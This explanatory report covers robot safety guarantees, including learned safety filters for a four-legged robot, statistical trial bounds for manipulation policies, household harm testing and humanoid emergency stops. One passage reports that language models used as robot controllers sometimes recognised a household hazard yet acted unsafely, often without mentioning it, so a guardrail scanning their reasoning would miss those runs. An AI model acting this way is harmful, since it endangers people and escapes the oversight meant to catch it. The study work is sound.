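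Suppose the robot faces a long wall and a disturbance makes it slide towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, even when it stands still. The robot has to turn about 104° before it can walk away as fast as it slides. This takes 0.9 s and brings it 0.42 m closer to the wall, so its value is its distance from the wall minus 0.42 m. If the disturbance can also slow its turning by 1 rad/s, the robot needs 0.85 m to avoid the wall. At 2 rad/s, it may not be able to turn at all.

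The model also limits the guarantee to collisions on a flat floor plan, because it can't describe a fall or a stumble on a stair. In a revised manuscript, Lin and colleagues narrow the task to "planar navigation" and assume that obstacles stand still. The robot dodged a box that someone put down in front of it, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

### From a laser scan to a value

Solving the game on a grid takes too long to repeat for each new view of a room, so Lin and colleagues solved it in advance for 1,000 random floor plans, each 10 m square with one to ten round obstacles and its own disturbance bound. They then trained a neural network that takes the robot's state, the disturbance bound and a laser scan, and predicts the game's value and how that value changes across states. Generating the data took about 35 minutes and training about eight hours, on a single graphics card.

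This adds the assumptions that the scans detect the obstacles and that real scans resemble the training scans. The network receives only 100 distances per scan, one every 3.6°, so a table leg 5 cm wide can fit between two neighbouring rays if it is more than 0.8 m away, although the rays may hit it as the robot moves. The training scans came from worlds with a few round obstacles and no walls.

### A disturbance bound that the robot measures

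In the earlier cases, somebody chose in advance the disturbance bound or its equivalent, such as the assumed walking speed of people near a factory arm. The four-legged robot instead estimates the bound itself as it walks.

The robot compares its actual position with where the model predicts it would be if there had been no disturbance over the last two seconds. If the model predicts 2 m of travel and the robot covered only 1.4 m, the disturbance averaged 0.3 m/s. The robot collects such estimates over another two seconds, drops the highest and lowest tenth, and sets the disturbance bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. It does this separately for position and heading.

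A standard could fix this procedure for many robots and floors without fixing the result. But the bound describes the floor the robot has just crossed. Take a robot that has been walking without any disturbance and then starts to slide at a steady 0.5 m/s. By the rule above, its estimated bound lags well behind:

| Time since the slide began | Estimated bound | Distance slid so far |
|---|---|---|
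| 0.5 s | 0.04 m/s | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 0.18 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 0.48 m/s | 1 m |

In the earlier example, the robot needed 0.42 m to get away from the wall. It slides that far in less than a second, while the disturbance estimate is still under 0.2 m/s. A shorter averaging time would speed up the response, but errors in the robot's estimated position would be mistaken for disturbances more often.

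Trimming the disturbance estimate also weakens the claim, because the theory requires the largest disturbance the robot can meet. The estimate excludes the most extreme values so that a few bad readings don't make the robot overly cautious.

### What conformal calibration does

The network sometimes overestimates the value, which makes the filter act too late. Lin and colleagues guard against this with *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that computes a safety margin from measured errors. The filter then acts once the predicted value drops to this margin rather than to zero.

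In a small version of the method, engineers draw 59 states at random, compare the predicted value with the exact one in each, and use the largest overestimate as the margin. If more than 5% of all states had a larger overestimate, the chance that all 59 draws missed them would be under $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the margin covers at least 95% of states.

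With more samples, they can discard some of the largest errors and get a smaller margin for the same error rate. Writing $\hat V$ for the network's prediction and $q$ for the margin, the result is

$$\Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\Pr(\hat V - V > q) \le \alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is the two-level form that Li and colleagues recommend, with one probability for the states and another for the random draw of the sample, $\mathcal D$. Lin and colleagues drew 10 million states and set $\delta$ to one in a trillion. For an error rate $\alpha$ of 1%, that lets them discard roughly the 97,800 largest errors. They found the following margins.

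| Share of states with a larger overestimate | Margin |
|---|---|
| At most 10% | 0.22 m |
| At most 1% | 0.49 m |
| At most 0.1% | 0.99 m |

They chose 0.49 m as a compromise between safety and progress.

The 1% is the share of states, drawn from simulated validation worlds, in which the network's estimate is too optimistic by more than 0.49 m. It is not a collision rate. One run of the robot passes through hundreds of states, so errors in 1% of states could affect far more than 1% of runs. But an overestimate in the middle of an empty room does no harm. The collision rate depends on where the errors are and how often the robot goes there, which the calibration doesn't measure.

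The one-in-a-trillion figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because the 10 million states come from only 100 validation worlds, and states in the same world share the same obstacles. If one in 50 new floor plans were much harder for the network than the rest, there would be a 13% chance that none of the 100 worlds had such a floor plan. Drawing more states from the same worlds wouldn't reduce that chance.

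*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) samples states the robot actually reaches, by running the system with its filter switched on and drawing one state from each run. Its result therefore depends on the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a margin calibrated under one controller is valid only for that controller, since a new one visits different states, and adds an allowance for the change. Lin and colleagues avoid that dependence by sampling states at random, but for the same reason their 1% is not the error rate of any particular controller. An aggressive planner could reach the bad states far more often than a cautious one.

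### A hundred trials with the filter

Lin and colleagues tested the real robot in a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half of the trials, an oil-soaked tarpaulin lay just in front of the first obstacle. Each controller made ten runs in each condition, with and without the filter. The table shows the number of collisions.

| Controller | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, filter | Slippery patch, no filter | Slippery patch, filter |
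|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned controller for everything | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles, learned gait | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles, Unitree's gait | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Straight to the goal, learned gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Straight to the goal, Unitree's gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 31 | 1 | 48 | 9 |

The filter evidently transfers between these controllers. It worked with learned and conventional gaits, and with planners that Lin and colleagues had not used to train it. Two of the five controllers ignore obstacles, and they account for 20 of the 31 collisions without the filter on the normal floor. But the filter also helped the three built to avoid obstacles, cutting their collisions from 11 to 1 in 30 runs on the normal floor and from 28 to 4 on the slippery one.

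The first controller in the table comes from Agile But Safe, which has its own safety part that doesn't adapt to slip. With that part, the controller still collided in 8 of 10 slippery runs, compared with 1 of 10 with the new filter.

The controller in the first row goes straight from sensor readings to leg movements, so there is no speed command for a filter to change. Lin and colleagues had to add a planner and a second locomotion controller that take over whenever the filter acts. Using one filter for every controller therefore still requires something on board that can carry out the filter's commands.

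The filter made the robot safer but slower. On the normal floor, the robot slowed from 1.67 to 0.94 m/s with the first controller, and the filter was active 64% of the time. In three of the 100 filtered runs, the robot avoided a collision but didn't reach the goal in time.

In simulation, Lin and colleagues also tested the filter with parts removed. With the planner that steers the robot straight to the goal, the robot collided in 80 of 100 runs without the filter and in 8 with the full filter. With the disturbance estimate removed, it collided in 79 runs, almost as many as with no filter. With the calibration margin removed, it collided in 55.

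### Why the robot still collided

The guarantee covers the worst case, so each of the ten collisions in the filtered trials means that at least one assumption was false. Lin and colleagues name three likely causes but don't say which collisions each one caused. A disturbance may exceed the estimated bound. The estimate lags after the floor changes. The network may also make errors that the calibration didn't cover, because real rooms differ from the validation worlds. The first two causes probably explain much of why there were nine collisions on the slippery floor and one on the normal floor, since the maze was otherwise the same.

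The filter's own arithmetic has a fourth weak point. It chooses the command $u$ and a number $s \ge 0$ that minimise

$$\|u - u_{\text{planner}}\|^2 + 1000\,s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{w}\dot V \ge -s,$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate at which the predicted value changes. With $s = 0$, this is the original rule that the value must not fall. The *slack variable* $s$ lets it fall after all, at a steep but finite price. With an exact value function, some command always satisfies the original rule. With a learned value and an estimated bound, there may be none, and the robot still has to do something. If it is drifting towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and no command can counter that, the filter sets $s$ to 0.5 and accepts that the value falls by half a metre every second. This is sensible engineering, but the formula puts no upper limit on $s$, so the filter can always produce a command whether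 or not a safe one exists.

All filters of this kind also have a timing problem. The proof assumes that the filter can act at the exact moment $V$ reaches zero, but a real robot decides at intervals and may be past that point by its next decision. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a small vehicle with a perfect model and perfect knowledge of its position, so that timing was the only source of error. With decisions every 0.1 to 0.4 s, the standard filter kept only 5 to 11 of 100 runs free of collisions. The overlap with an obstacle was typically a few centimetres at most.

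Borquez's remedy is to act one step earlier. It treats the unsafe set as a new failure set and finds every state from which the worst possible command could take the robot into that set before the next decision. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The rest still failed because the evasive commands also come from a theory that assumes the robot can change its command continuously.

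The four-legged robot's 0.49 m margin also gives some protection against this, because it makes the filter act early. But Lin and colleagues derived that margin from the network's errors alone. If the network's estimate is already 0.4 m too optimistic, only 0.09 m remains for timing errors, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers that in about 0.05 s.

### The filter in narrow corridors

A large margin is a problem in tight spaces. In a corridor less than 0.98 m wide, the robot is always within 0.49 m of a wall. A value can never exceed the distance to the nearest obstacle, so with a 0.49 m margin, an accurate network would keep the filter constantly active. With the 0.99 m margin, the same would happen in a corridor nearly 2 m wide.

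For their demonstrations in cluttered indoor spaces, Lin and colleagues switched the calibration off and used the network's raw output. They also discarded all laser readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot, which they believe was necessary because the training worlds had few obstacles and no walls. The robot got through, but the statistical claim no longer applied in narrow corridors, where small errors do the most harm and real scans differ most from the training data.

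A maker could handle this by excluding narrow passages from the robot's operational design domain, but that would rule out many homes and offices. It could also train on worlds with walls and calibrate again. That might shrink the errors in corridors, but the 0.49 m came from easy worlds, and harder ones could just as well require a larger distance.

### Filters for other machines

Later research has removed some of these assumptions, usually by adding others.

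*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a full-size car within the edges of a track. Its motion model has eight variables and includes tyre forces and the time the car takes to steer, so the disturbance no longer has to cover braking. The filter's network takes the shape of the track ahead and the grip of the road as inputs. In simulation, a single network kept the car on 11 tracks not used in its training, over a wide range of grip levels, as long as the grip input was correct.

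The filter performed much worse when given the wrong friction coefficient. With a true coefficient of 0.92, an error of 0.20 made the car leave the track in about 40% of runs, and an error of 0.30 in roughly 90%. Surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the assumed grip was too high or too low. For the following car, a pessimistic braking figure only lengthened the gap, so a standard could prescribe a cautious number. Here, corrections based on too little grip can themselves push the car off the track. Overestimating grip was still worse on slippery roads. At a true coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73% of runs, compared with 17% when assuming 0.52.

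On a real test track, a professional driver tried to leave the lane, and the filter altered the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car stayed in the lane in every session, even when the assumed grip was off by up to 0.12. All sessions were on dry pavement, and the car counted as in the lane if its centre of gravity was, even if part of its body was outside. Sahin and colleagues call their learned safe set "uncertified".

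*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* prevents learning errors from making the inside of a detected obstacle count as safe. It computes the distance to detected obstacles directly, and the network predicts only how much to subtract for the robot's motion. Because that amount can't be negative, the guarantee holds however inaccurate the prediction is. The network can still subtract too little and let the robot approach too fast, and the method doesn't protect against obstacles that the sensors miss. The same dissertation extends the method to moving obstacles and to models with up to 13 variables.

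Other groups have dropped the hand-written failure set. A distance function can express "don't touch the wall", but "don't spill the sweets" is hard to express that way. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) solves the reachability game inside a learned model of what the robot's camera will see next, so it doesn't need equations of motion or a formula for the harm. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the harm during operation by providing a picture of the situation to avoid. Both replace the model assumptions with an assumption about data. In the first study, a filter trained only on a red bag of Skittles didn't stop the arm from lifting bags of M&Ms.

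Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, also do without an explicit model, and they offer more practical evidence than most. In long trials, a real robot hand moved objects such as a lightbulb and a wineglass between its fingers. The filter cut the number of drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell only from 95.2% to 91.5%. They acknowledge that such filters learn from data "at the cost of guarantees". They also trained a separate filter for each object and each controller, so they gave up the transfer that Lin and colleagues sought.

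The most ambitious extension is to share a filter between robots with different bodies. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, did this in simulation for five two-armed robots, training on four and testing on the fifth. In each task, an obstacle the planner didn't know about stood in the way. Without the filter, the robots hit it in 64.1% of runs on average. The filter lowered this to 39.8% on robots it had trained with and to 49.8% on the one it had not. But on one of the five robots, a filter trained on the other four raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%. Nothing in the method would have revealed this beforehand, and Tabbara and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

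They contrast their filter with Any-Body Guard, another 2026 system, which reuses only its procedure across robots and recomputes the safe set for each one from a model of its joints and links. Any-Body Guard does provide a probabilistic guarantee.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) make the same division between shared and robot-specific parts. Their robots share a learned model that predicts which actions will probably succeed or cause a collision, but each robot has its own hand-specified shield that can veto any action. They argue that stopping distance, outline, joint limits and the steepest passable slope "must not be shared across platforms". The shield's constraints apply however wrong the learned model is, but they protect the real robot only if the shield's description of it errs on the safe side and the space that the sensors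 report as free really is free. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover unexpected loads or sensor blind spots.

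## A manipulation robot judged by repeated trials

The four-legged robot's filter needed just three variables because it only had to prevent collisions on a flat floor. A robot arm that clears a kitchen table touches cups, cloths, food and drawers, and nobody can write equations for all of them. Many such arms now run on a single vision–language–action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Roboticists call a learned controller like this a *policy*.

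No usable model predicts what such a policy will do in a kitchen. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, therefore treat the policy as a black box. They run the robot repeatedly, count the successes and failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. This *confidence bound* is more or less the only guarantee available for robots of this kind.

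### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot carries a mug from a table to a shelf in each trial and drops it with unknown probability $p$. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a drop is $(1-p)^n$. A robot that drops one mug in ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a drop, so 20 such trials don't rule out a drop rate of 10%.

The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

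$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$. The 59 samples in the small conformal calibration example came from the same equation.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
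| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

One dropped mug in 50 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, a failure rate of 5.8% means more than one failure a day on average.

As with the factory arm's detector, testing can't practically show a failure rate as low as one in a million, because three million two-minute trials would take one robot over 11 years without a break. Gao and colleagues point out that real trials also often need people to supervise them and reset the scene. A failure may also damage something.

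A standard could adopt this form of claim for every robot arm on the market, and could also fix the 95% and the number of trials. Writing the standard would require no knowledge of the policy, but each maker would have to run the trials on its own robot and tasks.

### Telling a better policy from a worse one

A maker may only want to know whether a new policy beats the old one. Supporting this comparative claim also takes more trials than one might expect.

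Suppose an old policy succeeds 60% of the time and a new one 70%. With 50 trials each, the measured difference has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, almost as much as the real difference of 10. The old policy has about a 17% chance of doing at least as well as the new one in these trials.

The usual design sets two requirements. If the policies are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time, and if the 10-point difference is real, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the success rates and $\bar p$ for their average, the number of trials per policy is

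$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{(1.32+0.56)^2}{0.1^2}.$$

Without the rounding, this comes to 356. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Telling 65% from 70% takes almost 1,400 trials per policy. Telling a policy that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time takes about 2,300 per policy.

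Few laboratories run close to that many trials, and Vincent and colleagues found that fewer than 50 was common. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, is one of the more thorough comparisons, with 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and conditions. The team warns of a "significant risk" that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

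### What the count takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the policy stays the same, and that the test conditions are a random sample of the conditions of use. Each assumption can fail in ordinary ways.

Trials stop being independent when they share a set-up. Suppose a maker runs ten trials in each of five kitchens, all without a failure. If success depends mostly on the kitchen, because of its lighting or the height of its worktop, the maker has learned little more than it would from five trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is 45% after five trials without a failure, compared with 5.8% after 50. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that runs into sunset, so the light changes between trials. They also warn against continuing until enough trials have gone well, and advise writing down beforehand the number of trials and the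 rule for choosing starting positions.

The Toyota team ran its trials with unusual care. For each starting position, they tested every policy once, in random order, and the person running the trial didn't know which policy was in control. An overlay on the camera picture helped that person put the objects back in the same place. These measures make the comparison between policies fair, but they don't make the laboratory representative of home kitchens.

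To check the scoring, other staff reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded success result in 2.31% of cases. Errors of that size hardly matter when a policy succeeds half the time, but they would make it impossible to show a failure rate of one in a million.

The second assumption fails with the first software update, because a bound applies to only one *checkpoint*, the exact state of the network at one point in its training. The Toyota team's intervals also do not account for randomness in training. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, extra training on that task made the policy substantially worse. It succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting pose.

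After finishing the trials, the team also found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Because of the cost, it checked the corrected policy in a smaller simulated experiment instead of repeating the real trials. A manufacturer that updates its robots every month would have to decide each time whether to repeat the trials. It could rely on the old results only by assuming that the update made nothing worse, which the trials were supposed to establish.

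The third assumption fails in new homes. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They then added other objects. When none of these was red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. When one was red, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%. The robot tended to move towards the red cup but often failed to grasp it.

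The researchers had guessed correctly which change would do harm, but such guesses are unreliable. In simulation, recolouring the objects and backgrounds badly hurt the policies for two tasks but made little difference to those for three others. A robot maker therefore can't list the features of a home that matter to its robot's policy and then check for them. It would need to test the robot in a random sample of its future customers' homes, and customers may rearrange the furniture afterwards.

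### Making few trials go further

Since real trials are expensive, statisticians and roboticists have looked for ways to get more out of them.

The standard method for calculating the bound for a single policy, called Clopper–Pearson, is slightly too cautious because the number of successes is always a whole number. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before calculating the bound, which makes the confidence level exactly 95%. To test this, they calculated 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 trials per bound, and compared them with success rates from 1,000 runs. On each task, between 90% and 97% of the bounds held. The method adds no assumption about the robot, but the number of trials has to be fixed in advance.

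The random number makes the new bound awkward to use for safety claims. After 50 trials without a failure, the standard upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. The new bound is 4.5% if the random number is 0.5, and zero if it is above 0.95. This is mathematically valid because the method is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, and the random number exceeds 0.95 only 5% of the time. But a regulator would be unlikely to accept a failure rate of zero that depended on a random draw.

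Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, shortened the comparison of two policies by letting the evaluator stop early. Their procedure works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evidence $X$ starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator updates it:

$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the size of the bet, which the procedure sets from earlier results. The evaluator declares the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check $X$ after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the error rate above 5%. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight straight wins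 are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 26.

Snyder and colleagues replayed the Toyota trials to see how early their procedure would have stopped. They scored the trials both as success or failure and with partial credit for the steps the robot completed.

| Trials | Score | Original number | Number needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Partial credit | 2,000 | 598 | 70% |
| Simulated | Success or failure | 2,000 | 1,488 | 26% |
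| Real | Partial credit | 500 | 286 | 43% |
| Real | Success or failure | 500 | 388 | 22% |

The 70% saving therefore applies to simulated trials with partial credit, and the saving is much smaller for real trials scored only as success or failure. An earlier sequential method designed for success-or-failure scores does slightly better on them. The savings also depend on the original numbers of trials, which were somewhat arbitrary, and they come from the easy comparisons. On the real robot, three of the five success-or-failure comparisons used all their trials without reaching a verdict.

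The procedure still needs independent trials under unchanging conditions. Giving partial credit also assumes that more progress is better. Snyder and colleagues consider a policy that completes 90% of a task "clearly better" than one that stays frozen throughout. That is surely right for usefulness, but it may not hold for safety. In one of the Toyota tasks the robot slices an apple, and a robot that dropped the knife near the end would score higher than one that never picked it up.

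A third approach adds simulated trials to the real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, first run a small number of trials twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. The average difference shows how far the simulator is off, and they use it to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

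$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs} + \text{average of all simulated trials}.$$

If the robot averages 0.50 in the paired trials and its simulated copy averages 0.58, the simulator overestimates the score by 0.08. If the average over all simulated trials is 0.62, the corrected estimate is 0.54.

In the main experiment, an arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the width of the 90% confidence interval for its average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval that narrow by over 25%. For a second, general-purpose policy, the reduction was over 20%.

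The saving depends on how well simulated results predict real ones. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the researchers left out the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The intervals are valid even with a poor simulator, but a maker can't tell whether the simulations will help until it has run some real trials.

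The method also assumes that the real and simulated scenes are random samples of the same conditions. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They used their 120 objects to represent the real world and took extra simulated objects from a digital library, leaving out those unlike anything in the real set.

None of these methods can verify a failure rate of one in a million. An interval 0.16 wide is useful for judging whether an arm can pick up groceries. But if a failure occurs in one home in a thousand and the simulator doesn't reproduce it, 60 paired trials would most likely miss it, so the correction would not account for it.

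### Harm in a task that succeeds

So far a failure has meant that the robot didn't do what it was told, which is a poor measure of harm in a home. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord runs around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never touches the pitcher and the lamp ends up in the right place, but the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor and it breaks. A test that checks only the lamp would count this as a success.

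A robot can also fail at its task without hurting anyone, for example by putting a hot drink down safely when it can't deliver it. Tsai and colleagues call this *safe non-completion* and want tests to count it separately from harmful failures and needless refusals.

In the earlier cases, engineers could describe the harm as a set of physical states, such as an arm touching a person or two cars overlapping. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that this approach fails in homes. A bowl of blueberries is safe to give most people but dangerous to give a one-year-old unless someone has cut them up, and serving peanuts is harmless unless the guest is allergic. They consider it infeasible to list all such rules.

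Harm can also depend on what happened earlier. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and a new request interrupts it while it rinses the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains in it, so the current camera image doesn't show whether wiping is safe.

This is a problem for the trials because testers usually reset the scene after each one, while in a home the cloth is still dirty when the next task begins. Even a perfect record in trials that all start from a clean scene is weak evidence of how well a robot will do its second task of the day. Tsai and colleagues propose comparing such tests with ones in which each task starts from whatever state the last one left.

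Stopping is also more complicated than in the factory, where a shorter stop was always better. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3° and spilling it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3°. With a person in the way, the robot would have to start the gentler stop earlier.

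Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but *SafeCasa* (2026) provides some of the missing measurements. Its researchers watched 100 simulated household runs of a learned policy, chose the four most relevant kinds of risky behaviour, and had annotators look for them in a larger set of runs. The next table shows the results for one group of 249 runs.

| | No unsafe behaviour | Unsafe behaviour | Total |
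|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 137 | 41 | 178 |
| Task failed | 29 | 42 | 71 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 249 |

The task failed in 29% of the runs and the robot behaved unsafely in 33%, but the two sets of runs only partly overlapped. Almost half of the unsafe runs were successes, and 29 of the 71 failures involved no unsafe behaviour. Among the successful runs, 23% were unsafe. At that rate, a robot that completed 50 tasks out of 50 would get the 5.8% bound on task failure despite behaving unsafely in about a dozen of them.

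These runs took place in a simulator, and the annotators labelled risky behaviour rather than injuries or breakages. Each of the six tasks had only one annotator, who flagged doubtful cases for a second look. Still, other simulated tests show the same gap. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) uses automatic rules instead of annotators, for example against pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies that succeeded in over 90% of tabletop tasks broke such rules in 18% to 28% of runs. Many of these violations may be trivial, since a slightly displaced bowl can count as one.

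A model can detect a danger and still fail to avoid it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve general-purpose models as robot controllers in scenes with household hazards. It describes GPT-6 Astra identifying a risk and then failing to act safely. In about half of the harmful runs, the models never mentioned the hazard or its victim, so a guardrail that searched their written reasoning for signs of danger would have missed those runs.

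A maker could apply the $3/n$ rule to harm by having someone judge after each trial whether the robot harmed anything. The mathematics would be the same, but the trials would have to include the hazards. Suppose that in one lamp-moving task out of a thousand, the cord runs around something breakable, and the robot always pulls that object down when this happens. Fifty random trials would have about a 5% chance of including such a task.

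Testers can set up the hazard on purpose. Tsai and colleagues suggest keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same and changing only the path of the cord. One such trial might reveal the fault, but someone would have to think of the cord first. These trials are also not a random sample of normal use, so their failure rate isn't the rate in people's homes. To estimate that rate from them, the maker would need to know how often cords run around pitchers.

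Some of these trials would also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition", and expect makers to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a real arm with both safe and unsafe instructions, but replaced the hazardous items with harmless props that looked like them. An experimenter judged from video whether the arm had completed the hazardous action, started it, carried out part of it or not engaged at all. Completing an unsafe instruction counted as harm, so the best possible success rate on those instructions was zero.

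Simulators can also estimate how severe the damage would be. *OopsieVerse* (2026) calculates mechanical, heat and liquid damage, though its researchers acknowledge that their formulas only approximate the physics of breaking and burning. Sinha and colleagues want makers to grade failures by severity. Without such grades, crushing a bag of crisps would count the same as scalding a child. They also want makers to continue testing after a robot goes on sale.

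## A humanoid that cannot be made safe by switching it off

As a last resort, the robot at the wall, the factory arm and the taxiing aircraft can all stop, and they then stay where they are without help from any computer. A humanoid standing on two legs needs its controller to keep shifting its weight and moving its feet, so it falls if someone cuts the power.

Suppose a robot 1.75 m tall loses power while leaning by 5° and topples like a rigid column. Its head hits the floor about 1.25 s later, at roughly 7 m/s. A real robot's knees may buckle first, which changes the fall, but the robot could still land on anyone within about 1.75 m.

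An emergency stop that cuts the power therefore increases the distance people have to keep. Take the figures from the factory arm: a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, and 0.2 m for intrusion and uncertainty. The person must still be out of reach when the robot lands, so even a robot that is standing still needs

$$S = 1.6 \times (0.1 + 1.25) + 1.75 + 0.2 = 4.1 \text{ m},$$

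compared with 1.09 m for the moving arm. Someone who presses the button while standing next to the robot may make things worse.

### Stopping without falling

Machine builders classify stops by whether and when the power is cut. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

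Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit, the company's two-legged robot for factories and warehouses, came to need more than a power switch. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Later versions carry the controller on board and make a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

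For the arm, it is enough to show that it stops in time. A humanoid has to keep balancing even when it stands still, so its guarantee must also specify how long it applies. If the chance of a fall is one in 100,000 per minute of standing, it is about 0.5% over an eight-hour shift.

Some hardware faults that are harmless in an arm are also dangerous in a humanoid. Arms commonly have brakes that springs close when the power fails, so a dead power supply just stops the arm. Suppose a robot's electronics fail eight times per million hours, and 95% of these failures only cut the power. An arm then has 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, which is good enough for PL d. In a humanoid with the same electronics, the power cuts are dangerous too, so all eight failures count, which is only good enough for PL b.

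Even when everything works, a walking robot can't stop instantly. The simplest model of walking treats the body as a point at a constant height $h$ above the floor. A robot moving at speed $v$ then comes to rest only if it puts a foot $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of that point, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h$ at 0.9 m, that distance is 0.30 m at 1 m/s, and 0.61 m after a shove speeds the robot up to 2 m/s. If a box or someone's foot is in the way, the robot can't stop in one step. Its safe set therefore depends on where its feet can land as well as on its distance from people.

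A humanoid can regain a true resting state by sitting or kneeling, if that posture is stable without power. The safe set then consists of the states from which the robot can get down without falling or hitting anyone. The controller that lowers it becomes the fallback, and someone has to show that this controller works from every state in that set.

### Training under a limit on violations

The four-legged robot's filter can't help with balance because its three-variable model leaves out the legs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) instead build the safety limit into the controller's training. They tested their method on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone.

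The trial and error of reinforcement learning usually takes place in a simulator, where engineers call each run a *rollout*. The usual way to discourage falls is to subtract points for them, but a policy may accept the penalty if falling now and then earns more points elsewhere. Mestres and colleagues set a limit instead. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), they define

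$$V(\theta) = \Pr(\text{at least one violation in an episode}) - \delta$$

and require $V(\theta) \le 0$. The limit $\delta$ is 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, and an episode lasts ten seconds.

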